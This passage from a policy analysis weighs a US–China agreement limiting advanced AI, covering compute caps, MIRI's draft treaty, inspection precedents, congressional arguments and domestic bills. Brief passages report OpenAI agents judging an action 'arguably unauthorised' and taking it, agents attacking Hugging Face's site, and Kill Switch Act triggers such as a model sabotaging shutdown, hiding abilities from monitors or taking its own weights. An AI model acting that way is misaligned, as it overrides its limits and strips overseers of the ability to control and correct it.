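Better algorithms undermine a limit on compute, so Scher and colleagues would also ban some of the research that produces them. A secret research project would be much harder to detect than a data center because it might need only a few people and ordinary computers, especially if they were looking for an alternative to today's methods.

Governments might be able to keep track of the people most likely to succeed in a hidden AI project. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building leading models. Governments could interview these people, check where they worked and place auditors in the organisations that worried them most. But tens of millions of people may have some basic knowledge of AI, and governments would not know to track a talented newcomer.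 *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 methods for checking limits on research, ranked by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits. The ranking is a useful start, but nobody has tested the methods on a hidden project.

Whistleblowers can reveal things that satellites and meters miss, including a government's intentions. Baker and colleagues point out that even a network of thousands of consumer computers would probably involve many accomplices, any of whom might reveal it. Scher and colleagues propose that governments protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. Asylum would matter most for someone in China who reports a state project, because local courts would be unlikely to protect them. Such a programme could start quickly, but nobody can know how many violations it would miss.

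Incident reports help with accidents but not with cheating, because they depend on a company noticing what its system has done and being willing to admit it. In July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its site four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, so a rule requiring OpenAI to report at once would not have produced the first warning.

Testing a model's capabilities comes closest to measuring the dangers legislators fear. Government testers can already ask a model to find security flaws or plan the production of a pathogen. But a poor result does not prove that the model lacks the ability, and testers cannot examine a model they don't know exists. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities, but they propose limiting compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training.

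### The most detailed draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued in a 2025 book that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The institute's draft agreement is accordingly much stricter than any proposal in Congress.

It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the bill's limit, and further training of existing models above 10^23 operations. Developers would need advance approval for training between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and could train freely below 10^22. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared site open to inspection.

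The limit of 16 chips follows from a calculation like the one above. Scher and colleagues assume the chips are used somewhat more efficiently and find that 16 would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore train a small model, but would need years to train a forbidden one.

The difference in assumptions matters to a treaty's drafters. Chips can do more operations a second if they use less precise numbers, and at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in 117 days instead of 289. The draft therefore defines how to count operations and uses the higher of two possible counts.

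The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which they could later expand. The council would act by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the inspections and keep the register of chips, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the body's director could act alone to change the limits for up to 30 days.

Developers would find the approval process intrusive. Before any run above 10^22 operations, they would have to show the agency their training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors on site would then both have to approve the run in writing. An American company would therefore need a Chinese inspector's approval for a run using a thousandth of the compute that the Sanders–Casar bill allows even during its pause.

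Governments would have 120 days to register every cluster above the 16-chip threshold. An appendix gives a slower timetable. Inspectors would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day and those of more than 1,000 by the tenth, but could take up to two years to find the smallest. For most of that time, the agreement would depend on owners reporting their own clusters.

If one country suspected another of hiding something, it could ask for a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours of approval. Each country would have to accept up to 20 a year. But the council would have to approve each one by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The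 draft lets the United States and China keep using their own satellites and intelligence services, and either could treat the other's refusal as a reason to leave.

Enforcement would begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the chips of a country trying to build superintelligence, even one outside the agreement, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. These threats might deter a small state, but they are much less believable between the United States and China, because a nuclear power might retaliate for an attack on its data centers despite its promise. A country leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

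Scher and colleagues acknowledge many problems with the draft. They say the political will for it does not exist, it would give up the American lead in AI, and inspections could leak secrets. They call their numerical limits guesses. They say powers to track chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, although they think an uncontrolled race would concentrate power more. They also expect a secret state project would remain possible, and that a new method needing far less compute could defeat the monitoring.

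They also propose a gradual route in which the United States and China would start with joint declarations and research on verification, then set up secure channels and notify each other of large training runs, and only later accept limits. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September belongs to the early steps, as does the work on testing and verification standards that Liccardo and Kiley want to fund.

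### The comparison with nuclear missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Sanders probably had in mind when he cited Reagan and Gorbachev, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side listed its missiles and their locations. Inspectors then counted the missiles, watched their destruction and made short-notice visits to the listed sites, up to 20 a year at first and fewer later.

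Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, American inspectors continuously monitored the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. They could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but had no right to move freely inside the factories. Inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after years of complaints had failed to resolve the dispute. The treaty provided for thorough inspections of listed sites, but detecting violations elsewhere depended on intelligence.

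AI chips resemble those missiles in some ways that would help inspectors. Only a few factories can make the best chips, so inspectors could watch the factory gates, and a big data center is as visible from space as a missile base. But inspectors can't tell from outside a data center which model its chips are training, the way they can weigh a truck to check whether it might be carrying a missile. They would need meters, records and cameras inside the building.

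Unlike a missile, a trained model is a file that can be copied, so destroying the original would not prove that no copies remain. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would fit on a one-terabyte drive that an employee could carry out in a pocket. Inspectors would therefore have to catch a forbidden training run before it finished. Scher and colleagues accept that it is too late to recall powerful models that developers have already released publicly, and would only restrict further training on them.

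The International Atomic Energy Agency is a better precedent than a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, because the chips that could train a superintelligence also have civilian uses, such as running chatbots, fraud checks and medical research, while companies have no commercial need for the missiles. The agency lets countries run nuclear reactors on condition that inspectors can see what happens to the fuel, which it monitors with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* made a similar comparison, describing Sanders as wanting superintelligence to be "as radioactive as enriched uranium".

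Inspectors can weigh uranium, and a shortfall in a country's accounts is evidence that somebody has diverted it. But a forbidden training run doesn't use up the chips or change how they look, so a gap of a few weeks in monitoring could hide the whole violation.

The INF missiles belonged to the two governments, which could open their own bases to inspectors, but most large American data centers belong to private companies and hold their customers' data. Private ownership need not prevent inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers commercial chemical plants, and American regulators station their own inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Foreign inspectors in a data center that also serves the Pentagon would be much harder to accept, so the draft agreement allows less intrusive checks at sensitive military and intelligence sites. The same rule would apply to China's sensitive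 sites, and a government planning to cheat would probably put its training run at such a site.

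## The argument over restraint and racing China

The members of Congress who want a binding agreement with China make a case with five steps, though no single speech or bill sets them all out:

1. Advanced AI may escape human control.
2. Restraint by one country is not enough, because another country may build the dangerous system anyway.
3. China also has an interest in avoiding a loss of control.
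4. Each country can check whether the other is keeping its promises.
5. The added safety is worth the benefits that people would lose or have to wait for.

An agreement to limit AI makes little sense if any of these claims is false. Opponents in Congress mostly accept that restraint by one country is not enough, and they treat this as a reason to reject the Sanders–Casar bill, which would stop American companies before anyone else had agreed to stop.

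### Whether advanced AI may escape control

Daniel Castro, who runs the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, rejected the bill the day Sanders and Casar announced it. He argued that the benefits of AI are already tangible while "many of the most dire risks remain speculative" (ITIF, 2026). That is a fair description of the risks from superintelligence, since nobody has built it.

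Supporters reply that the evidence has changed. A computing professor in Singapore told the broadcaster CNA that warnings about loss of control were closer to thought experiments than to incident reports in 2023. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown*, he pointed out that OpenAI's agents had reasoned in July that an action was "arguably unauthorised" and then taken it. So an agent can recognise a limit and ignore it. The incident doesn't show that a system would defeat a determined attempt to switch it off, which the sponsors' worst predictions assume.

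"Speculative" also doesn't mean unlikely. Castro wants safety research and testing to continue, so he probably doesn't think the danger is negligible. He and Casar seem to disagree mainly about how large the risk is and whether companies should keep building stronger systems while researchers work on safety.

### Whether one country can hold back alone

Speaker Johnson told CNN on 13 September that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", according to The Straits Times. Nine days later he ruled out a moratorium and said that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026). Castro predicts that China "will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does".

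Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, made the same point at an event in Washington on 16 September. According to MeriTalk, he said it was "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to hope that China would copy American limits out of admiration for them.

At the same event, Casar called for an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China", so he was not counting on Chinese altruism. But his bill would not require a treaty first, so Guthrie's complaint applies more strongly to the bill than to the speech.

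Casar's most general reply is that nobody can win this race. He compared the two countries to a car heading for a cliff, saying "if you win the race, you fall off the edge". That argument would be decisive if the most powerful systems were certain to escape control. If they only might, the winner could also gain an enormous economic and military advantage. Senator Ted Cruz, Republican of Texas, has said that if "killer robots" are inevitable he would rather they were American than Chinese, according to Common Dreams (2026), but this assumes that someone in America would still control them.

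Casar also says that an American pause would slow China, because Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. This is partly right, because distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, and a pause would cut off the supply of new American ones. But Chinese companies could keep distilling the American models already on the market, and could train their own above 10^25 operations while American companies could not. The pause would hold them back most after they had caught up with the last American release, when the United States would already have lost its lead. That lead may already be small. Sputnik cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent.

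His remaining reply is that rules at home would show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Some evidence supports this. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes a social media account linked to Chinese state media as saying that substantive talks could begin only after Washington had shown that safety rules bound its own companies.

Biological weapons control is an awkward precedent for Casar. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His decision may well have helped, since both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. But the Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme for two decades, and the convention had no inspectors to detect this.

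Some people who favour international rules still oppose acting alone. Gary Marcus, who supported global oversight of AI in his 2023 Senate testimony, called "a permanent, unilateral ban" too broad, according to ChinaTechNews' *'Corporate Death Penalty'* (2026), a repost of a Fox News report. He thought such a ban guaranteed that the United States would fall behind, though he found parts of the bill defensible.

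The objection is weaker against rules that would barely slow companies down. Requiring them to test models and report accidents would not hand China a lead. Anthony Tung, a Singaporean professor quoted in The Business Times' *As AI firms call for accountability and limits, an opportunity beckons*, expects a slowdown by American companies alone to be "fragile", but does not think that justifies leaving safeguards voluntary. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, writes that American companies seem to feel the most pressure from one another, even though they often cite China as the reason they can't slow down. If so, a domestic law could relieve much of the pressure on them, although it would not restrain Chinese companies.

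### Whether China shares the interest

American and Chinese officials often mean different things by AI risk. In the United States, much of the debate concerns systems that escape control, while Chinese officials have talked more about misinformation and chatbots that give politically forbidden answers. Jeffrey Ding, who studies the competition at George Washington University, told News Times (2026) that cooperation on a strategic technology is hard enough without disagreement about "what problem we're trying to tackle". According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers mostly regard AI as powerful but governable.

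Supporters of an agreement can point to Chinese statements that favor restraint. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes a Chinese ambassador who told the UN Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI has a reason to look for encouraging signs, because its strict draft agreement would need China's consent. A diplomat's speech also commits his government to very little.

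The work of Chinese researchers is better evidence. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder thought its results resembled his company's. In September China published a new version of its AI safety framework. According to Haber.ba's *Nova velika bitka SAD-a i Kine*, a Bosnian report, it covers risks from AI agents and from systems that improve themselves. The Communist Party also has its own reason to worry, because an AI system that nobody controls would threaten its rule whether the system was built in China or the United States.

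China's interest in avoiding accidents does not mean it wants a pause, which would keep it in second place. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. In the Bosnian report, an analyst at the research firm Omdia says China sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve the American advantage.

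The shared interest is therefore a stronger argument for common tests and accident warnings than for a pause. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement "may be near impossible", but that it would be enough for Trump and Xi to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries. That would fall well short of what the senators and Casar are asking for.

### Whether either side could trust the other's promise

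One of Trump's AI advisers told Fox News that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". The evidence in the previous section suggests he is too pessimistic about large data centers, which satellites can already find, but closer to the truth about small sites and secret research.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) objects instead that China favours arms control on AI because it "intends to cheat". It argues that American courts would make American companies obey an agreement, while the party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. The point about American companies is strong. One that broke the rules would face prosecutors, journalists and its own employees, while a Chinese company acting on state orders would have much less to fear at home.

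But this objection is in tension with Castro's. He expects China to refuse to stop, whereas the institute expects China to agree readily and then break its word. Both outcomes would be bad for the United States, but a refusal would become clear during the negotiations and, unless Congress had already imposed a pause, before the United States had given anything up. Only a broken agreement would require inspectors to detect it.

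The Chinese Communist Party's power over companies could also help an agreement. In July 2021 the Chinese government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, which wiped out most of a very large industry within months. A government that can do that could also shut down a laboratory's training run if it wanted to. Inspectors would have difficulty if it wanted the training to continue.

### Whether the delay is worth its cost

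Castro says a ban would sacrifice benefits such as medical breakthroughs, faster science and lower costs for families. Casar replies that he wants to halt only the most advanced systems, and only until a federal agency is ready to oversee them. People could keep using existing AI for research and medicine in the meantime.

That answers part of the objection. A pause delays benefits, and a permanent ban on superintelligence may prevent some of them entirely. If a stronger model would have helped find a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, a one-year pause would lead to about 100,000 additional deaths, and a permanent ban would lead to that many every year until researchers found the treatment some other way.

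Supporters would weigh this against the chance of a catastrophe. If a pause reduced the probability that AI would kill 8 billion people by one in 10,000, it would save 800,000 lives on average. If the reduction were one in 100,000, it would save 80,000, and the pause would cause more deaths than it prevented. Nobody can measure such small changes in the probability of something that has never happened, so legislators who argue over these figures are mostly arguing about their guesses.

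Bo An, a professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore who supports a targeted slowdown, told The Business Times that "a delay alone achieves little" unless the extra time produces better safeguards. The Sanders–Casar pause would give the government time to write rules, but it is less clear whether it would help scientists make AI safer, because some safety research involves experiments on the strongest models, and companies could not train new ones.

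### Federal power and a ban that is hard to lift

Some opponents worry more about government regulation than about China. In March, Speaker Johnson said that America would win the AI race if its government resisted "the siren song of control" (Elkind 2026, *Johnson says US will win AI race*). In the same speech, he promised to "regulate only where we must" (Speaker Johnson's office 2026).

A President could use the Sanders–Casar department's considerable power to threaten the charter of a company that had annoyed him. Tung worries that uniform rules might entrench the large companies they were meant to restrain, because a company with thousands of lawyers and engineers can handle an approval process better than a startup.

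Casar compares the department to the agency that Congress created for nuclear weapons, and argues that a technology its own makers call that dangerous needs a federal regulator. That agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, is also a cautionary example, because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974 after years of criticism that the two jobs conflicted. Sanders would add that refusing to regulate also leaves power concentrated in the hands of a few unelected executives.

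The ban on superintelligence would also be hard to lift, because it has no end date. If researchers showed in 2035 that they could build such a system safely, Congress would have to pass a new law, and 41 senators could normally block it. Bans can remain after the reasons for them have gone. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration prohibited civilian supersonic flight over American land because of the noise. Engineers later spent years on quieter designs, but the rule was still in force in 2025, when Trump ordered the agency to repeal it.

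Supporters can answer that Congress can repeal a mistaken ban, even if slowly, whereas nobody may be able to recall a superintelligence. Congress could also give the ban an expiry date, as it has for some surveillance powers, and renew it if the danger remained. A temporary ban would reassure China less, though, especially if it lapsed while a treaty was still in force.

### The choice as a two-country game

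A simple model helps show why people who accept most of the same facts still disagree about an agreement. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to restrain their developers or let them race, without knowing what the other will do. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

| What the countries do | If winning the race pays best | If the winner may also lose control |
|---|---|---|
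| Both restrain | 3 each | 4 each |
| One races alone | Racer 4, other 0 | Racer 3, other 0 |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

In the middle column, racing is always the better choice for the United States. If China restrains, the United States scores 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If China races, the United States scores 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. The same reasoning applies to China, so both countries race and each scores 1, although both could have scored 3 by restraining. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is close to how Johnson and Guthrie describe the situation.

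Inspections might solve a prisoner's dilemma that goodwill can't. If one of the two countries breaks an agreement to restrain and inspectors catch it in time, the other starts racing too, and the cheater scores 1 instead of 4. With a one-in-three chance of being caught, cheating scores 3 on average, the same as keeping the agreement, so keeping it is the better choice if inspectors would catch more than a third of cheats. This assumes that the honest country can still catch up once it finds out.

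In the right-hand column, the best choice depends on what the other country will do. If the United States thinks there is a probability p that China will show restraint, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so restraint is better when p is above one half. At 60 percent, restraint scores 2.4 and racing scores 2.2. At 40 percent, restraint scores 1.6 and racing scores 1.8. Each country would be glad to show restraint but needs some assurance that the other will too.

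This second game is a stag hunt, named after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) argues that the real competition resembles a stag hunt because one country's use of an AI model doesn't stop another from using it, so both can gain. That holds for a chatbot or a medical tool, but not for a military advantage, which one side has only if the other doesn't. The Business Times' *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?* argues that AI capability can't be traded like tariffs because both governments think it determines their relative power.

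The probability of losing control links the two columns. If any race had some chance of producing a system that escapes and leaves both countries with nothing, the middle column's scores for outcomes with a race would fall. At a 10 percent chance, racing alone would be worth 3.6, still more than the 3 for mutual restraint. Above 25 percent, it would be worth less than 3, so a country that was sure the other would restrain should also restrain. At 40 percent, a country should restrain if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to restrain, as in the right-hand column.

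These percentages depend on the invented scores. If winning alone were worth only 3.2, the tipping point would fall from 25 percent to about 6 percent. A legislator who puts the risk at 2 percent and one who puts it at 30 percent could therefore agree about China and still vote differently.

Casar's cliff would be a third game, in which every outcome except mutual restraint scores 0 because the escaped system harms everyone. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a misaligned American superintelligence could disempower both the United States and China. In that game, restraint never scores lower than racing, whatever China does, which would explain why the bill doesn't wait for an agreement. Liccardo seems nearer the middle column. In *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, Liccardo (2026) warned that slowing innovation would let China write the rules for the next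 century, and his bill with Kiley seeks common tests without asking anyone to stop.

The two countries may also judge the risks of racing differently. If Chinese officials believe that AI can be controlled, they may conclude that racing is their best choice whatever America does. An American President who knew this would race as well, even if he privately feared losing control. Persuading Chinese officials that the danger is real might then matter as much as inspecting their data centers, and expert meetings of the kind Liccardo and Kiley want could help.

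### Denying China chips

Some members of Congress would rather weaken China's position than bargain with it. In November 2025, Senators Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced S. Res. 490, a non-binding simple resolution supporting limits on AI chip sales to China. Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* reported that a senator from each party had joined them as cosponsors.

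Coons and Cotton want the Senate to applaud the government's efforts to deny China advanced chips and affirm that continuing them is important. According to their text, American companies produce 43 to 120 times as much AI computing power as their Chinese competitors. They call China's lack of computing power the main obstacle to its progress. Babic and Wong recount that about a month later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 processors to China, subject to a 25 percent fee.

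The Democratic leader in the Senate, Chuck Schumer, raised the subject again on 14 September 2026, when he demanded a classified briefing for all senators on Chinese access to advanced chips, the testing of frontier models and the threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks. The demand did not include any proposal for new limits on chip sales.

A person can favour racing China without wanting to deny it chips. In a statement for ITIF (2025), Castro criticised the Biden administration's broad chip-export rule because he thought it would alienate partners by pressing them to choose between the United States and China. Roll Call (2026) found that members of both parties use the race to justify very different policies. Guthrie has cited China's high-speed railways in arguing for faster broadband permits.

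The evidence on whether chip controls work is mixed. Chinese researchers have named chips as their bottleneck, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the blogger JL (2026) reprinted in *Chinese AI Leaders Now Admit They Can't Surpass US Without Better Chips*. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby argues in an interview with The Wire China that the controls have failed and that the United States and China should negotiate a safety agreement instead. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* says earlier restrictions may have sped up Chinese technology by forcing the country to rely on itself. Chip limits could slow a country's largest training runs and still leave it with competitive models, so the researchers' complaint is consistent with the narrow gap in performance.

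### Whether denial and agreement conflict

Casar and Cantwell support both export controls and international agreements. The combination has a Cold War precedent. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom, and in that period Washington and Moscow signed SALT I and the INF Treaty.

Under the stag-hunt scores, denying China chips could make American restraint easier and Chinese restraint harder. If China has few chips, the United States loses less by restraining while China races. Suppose the US score for that outcome rises from 0 to 0.5. The United States should then restrain if it thinks China is more than 33 percent likely to do the same, instead of 50 percent. But mutual restraint is worth less to a country that would be stuck behind. If China's score for mutual restraint falls from 4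 to 3.5, Chinese officials would need to be more than 67 percent sure that the United States would restrain.

Chinese commentators already read American proposals as attempts to slow rivals down. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, told the state-run Global Times that companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running", according to Sputnik. Both outlets have political reasons to publicise that view, but a government that was behind in AI would probably suspect the same.

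Denying China chips might also make an agreement harder to verify. According to CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026), chip limits have pushed Chinese companies towards efficient models. Anyone violating an agreement could train such models at smaller, less visible sites.

The United States could instead offer chips in exchange for an agreement. It might, for example, allow more sales to data centers that accept inspectors, which would give China something to lose by cheating. Singer wants talks about the most extreme risks but thinks Washington should reject any deal that trades chips for safety promises. Chip controls were not on the agenda of the September summit, according to The Business Times. Without chips to offer, American negotiators would have to rely mainly on China's fear of losing control of AI.

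## Enacted law and the domestic bills before Congress

No federal law in force requires the United States to seek an agreement on advanced AI or forbids it from making one. No federal agency has clear authority to stop an American company from training a model in the United States. If the United States signed a treaty with China limiting training runs, Congress would have to write most of the rules needed to make American companies comply.

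Congress has enacted very little AI law of any kind. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on 3 August, describes dozens of bills but lists only one that has become law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent. The tracker is selective, however, and a few older or larger laws concern relations with other countries.

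### Federal laws that touch on an agreement

Congress passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as part of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2021. It created a research programme partly to support cooperation with "strategic allies" on developing and assessing trustworthy AI. Officials could cite that wording to justify joint research with Britain or Japan, but it gives them no instructions about China and no power over private companies.

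The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 is more relevant to a US–China agreement. It states as US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a President's decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi had publicly affirmed a similar principle in November 2024, so negotiators could turn this narrow point of agreement into a binding rule without asking Congress to change its position. But the clause is a statement of policy, and it does not cover other military uses of AI.

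Federal testing of new models depends on the companies' consent, because CAISI cannot compel them to hand over a model. CAISI already works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

### The law behind chip export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the government's strongest existing tool. It lets the President control exports of goods, software and technical information, and the Commerce Department issues the rules and licences. The rules also cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so the government can stop a Taiwanese factory from supplying a Chinese customer.

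Congress listed fulfilling "declared international obligations" among the act's purposes, and said that controls work best when several countries adopt them. Commerce could therefore use the act to carry out part of an AI agreement without a new law. For example, if the United States and China agreed to keep large clusters of chips out of countries that refused inspections, Commerce could immediately start denying licences for those countries.

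The act can also cover models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of some models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act said Commerce had imposed its June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models because of the models' advanced hacking abilities, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*.

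An export law does not let Commerce limit what a company trains in Texas and sells to Americans. If a company broke a treaty, Commerce could pressure it by refusing it licences to serve foreign customers, and could defend this as fulfilling an international obligation. The company would lose sales abroad but would still have the forbidden model.

### What the states require

States have gone further than Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The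 maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois also has a frontier safety law. California and New York do not require permission to train a model or limit its size. American negotiators could still cite these laws if Chinese officials asked what binds American companies at home.

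A treaty would leave most of these duties in place, because a company can both obey a cap on training and publish a safety plan. Where a treaty and a duty conflicted, federal law would prevail. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Second World War. The Court held that the law interfered with President Bill Clinton's policy of relying on voluntary settlements, which he had pursued through executive agreements with European governments. If an AI agreement promised to keep inspection results confidential, a company might use the same argument against a state that wanted to publish them.

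Congress may displace the state laws well before any treaty exists. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act that would block state rules on AI model development for three years. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that critics found this hard to distinguish from abolishing those laws. An earlier attempt to override state AI laws through the defence act for fiscal year 2026 failed.

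The draft would replace the state rules with federal ones modelled partly on them (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). But the federal transparency and audit duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. An agreement with China that relied on those audits could still be in force after the law requiring them had expired.

### The international clauses in the domestic bills

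Apart from the Sanders–Casar and Liccardo–Kiley proposals, the main AI bills before Congress do not call for binding international limits. Two of them contain sections on working with other governments, which cover standards and research.

Senators Todd Young, Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper, two Republicans and two Democrats, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) on 26 February. Like the 2024 bill of the same name, it would direct the Commerce Department to seek "alliances or coalitions with like-minded governments" that would support technical standards led by private companies. Such standards, which might specify how to test whether a model leaks its training data, are voluntary unless another law makes them compulsory. The coalitions would also share research data and measures for protecting technology, and encourage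 approaches to governance that "counter influence from foreign adversaries".

China could not join until the US Trade Representative found that China was keeping the promises it made on entering the World Trade Organization. The Trade Representative has reported for years that it is not. Even after a favourable finding, four senior officials would have to explain to Congress why cooperation served national security, how they would deal with human rights, and whether they could continuously monitor China's commitments.

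Cantwell sponsored this clause in February, and in September she signed the letter asking Trump for a formal agreement with China. The two positions are compatible because the clause covers only the standards coalitions, and the President could negotiate with China separately. A senator opposed to such an agreement might still point out that the bill expressly protects separate talks with "emerging economies" but does not mention talks with rivals.

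The Obernolte–Trahan draft, published as the House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has an international section that shares its title with the one in S. 3952 and ends with much the same conditions on China. Elsewhere, the draft would have CAISI, in consultation with the Secretary of State, coordinate American participation in international forums on AI "standards, evaluations, and governance". "Governance" is broad enough to cover talks about binding rules. CAISI would also evaluate foreign competitors' models and compare their security practices with American ones, so negotiators would know more about what Chinese companies could accept.

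The Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (S. 4456) is a chip export bill that does not mention an international agreement, but it would affect what the United States could offer in one. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in April 2026 with cosponsors including Elizabeth Warren and Tom Cotton. It would cancel existing licences to sell advanced data-center chips to China and several other countries, and block new ones until the administration had sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The Commerce Department would then have to give Congress 30 days' notice of each proposed sale.

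The bill would ban outright the export of chips that score 21,000 or above on a processing measure the export rules already use. The threshold would be much lower for chips first sold after 1 January 2026. Nvidia's H200, which Trump agreed to let the company sell to China, scores about 15,800, so Commerce could still license it. Negotiators could therefore offer H200s in return for inspections, subject to the bill's conditions, but not newer chips of similar strength.

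Those conditions might help with verification. For each sale, Commerce would have to tell Congress who the user was and how many chips they would receive, and certify that it had verifiable ways to ensure the user was not helping a foreign military or intelligence service. These reports would amount to a partial register of American chips in China, though probably a short one, because few Chinese buyers could meet the conditions.

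### What the domestic bills could contribute

The AI Kill Switch Act, by Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give the government its most direct power over a running system. Developers of the strongest systems would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security would order any such action, and the company would carry it out.

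Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists events that could lead to an order, including a model sabotaging an attempt to shut it down, hiding its abilities from monitors, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended conduct that killed at least 10 people or did $100 million in damage would also count. Officials would have to match the order to the danger, so they might first tell a company to disable one capability or give the system less computing power. They could then check compliance through audits and on-site inspections.

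These powers would suit an agreement that required each country to shut down an escaped commercial model, but not one that capped training. The bill covers a system only once it has earned at least $500 million in a year, and a model still in training has earned nothing.

The bill's other threshold is a training cost of more than $100 million at American cloud prices. At $2 per chip-hour and the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. If prices halved, a model would need twice as much computation, about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, to reach the threshold. A treaty's drafters would probably want a threshold that falls as training methods improve.

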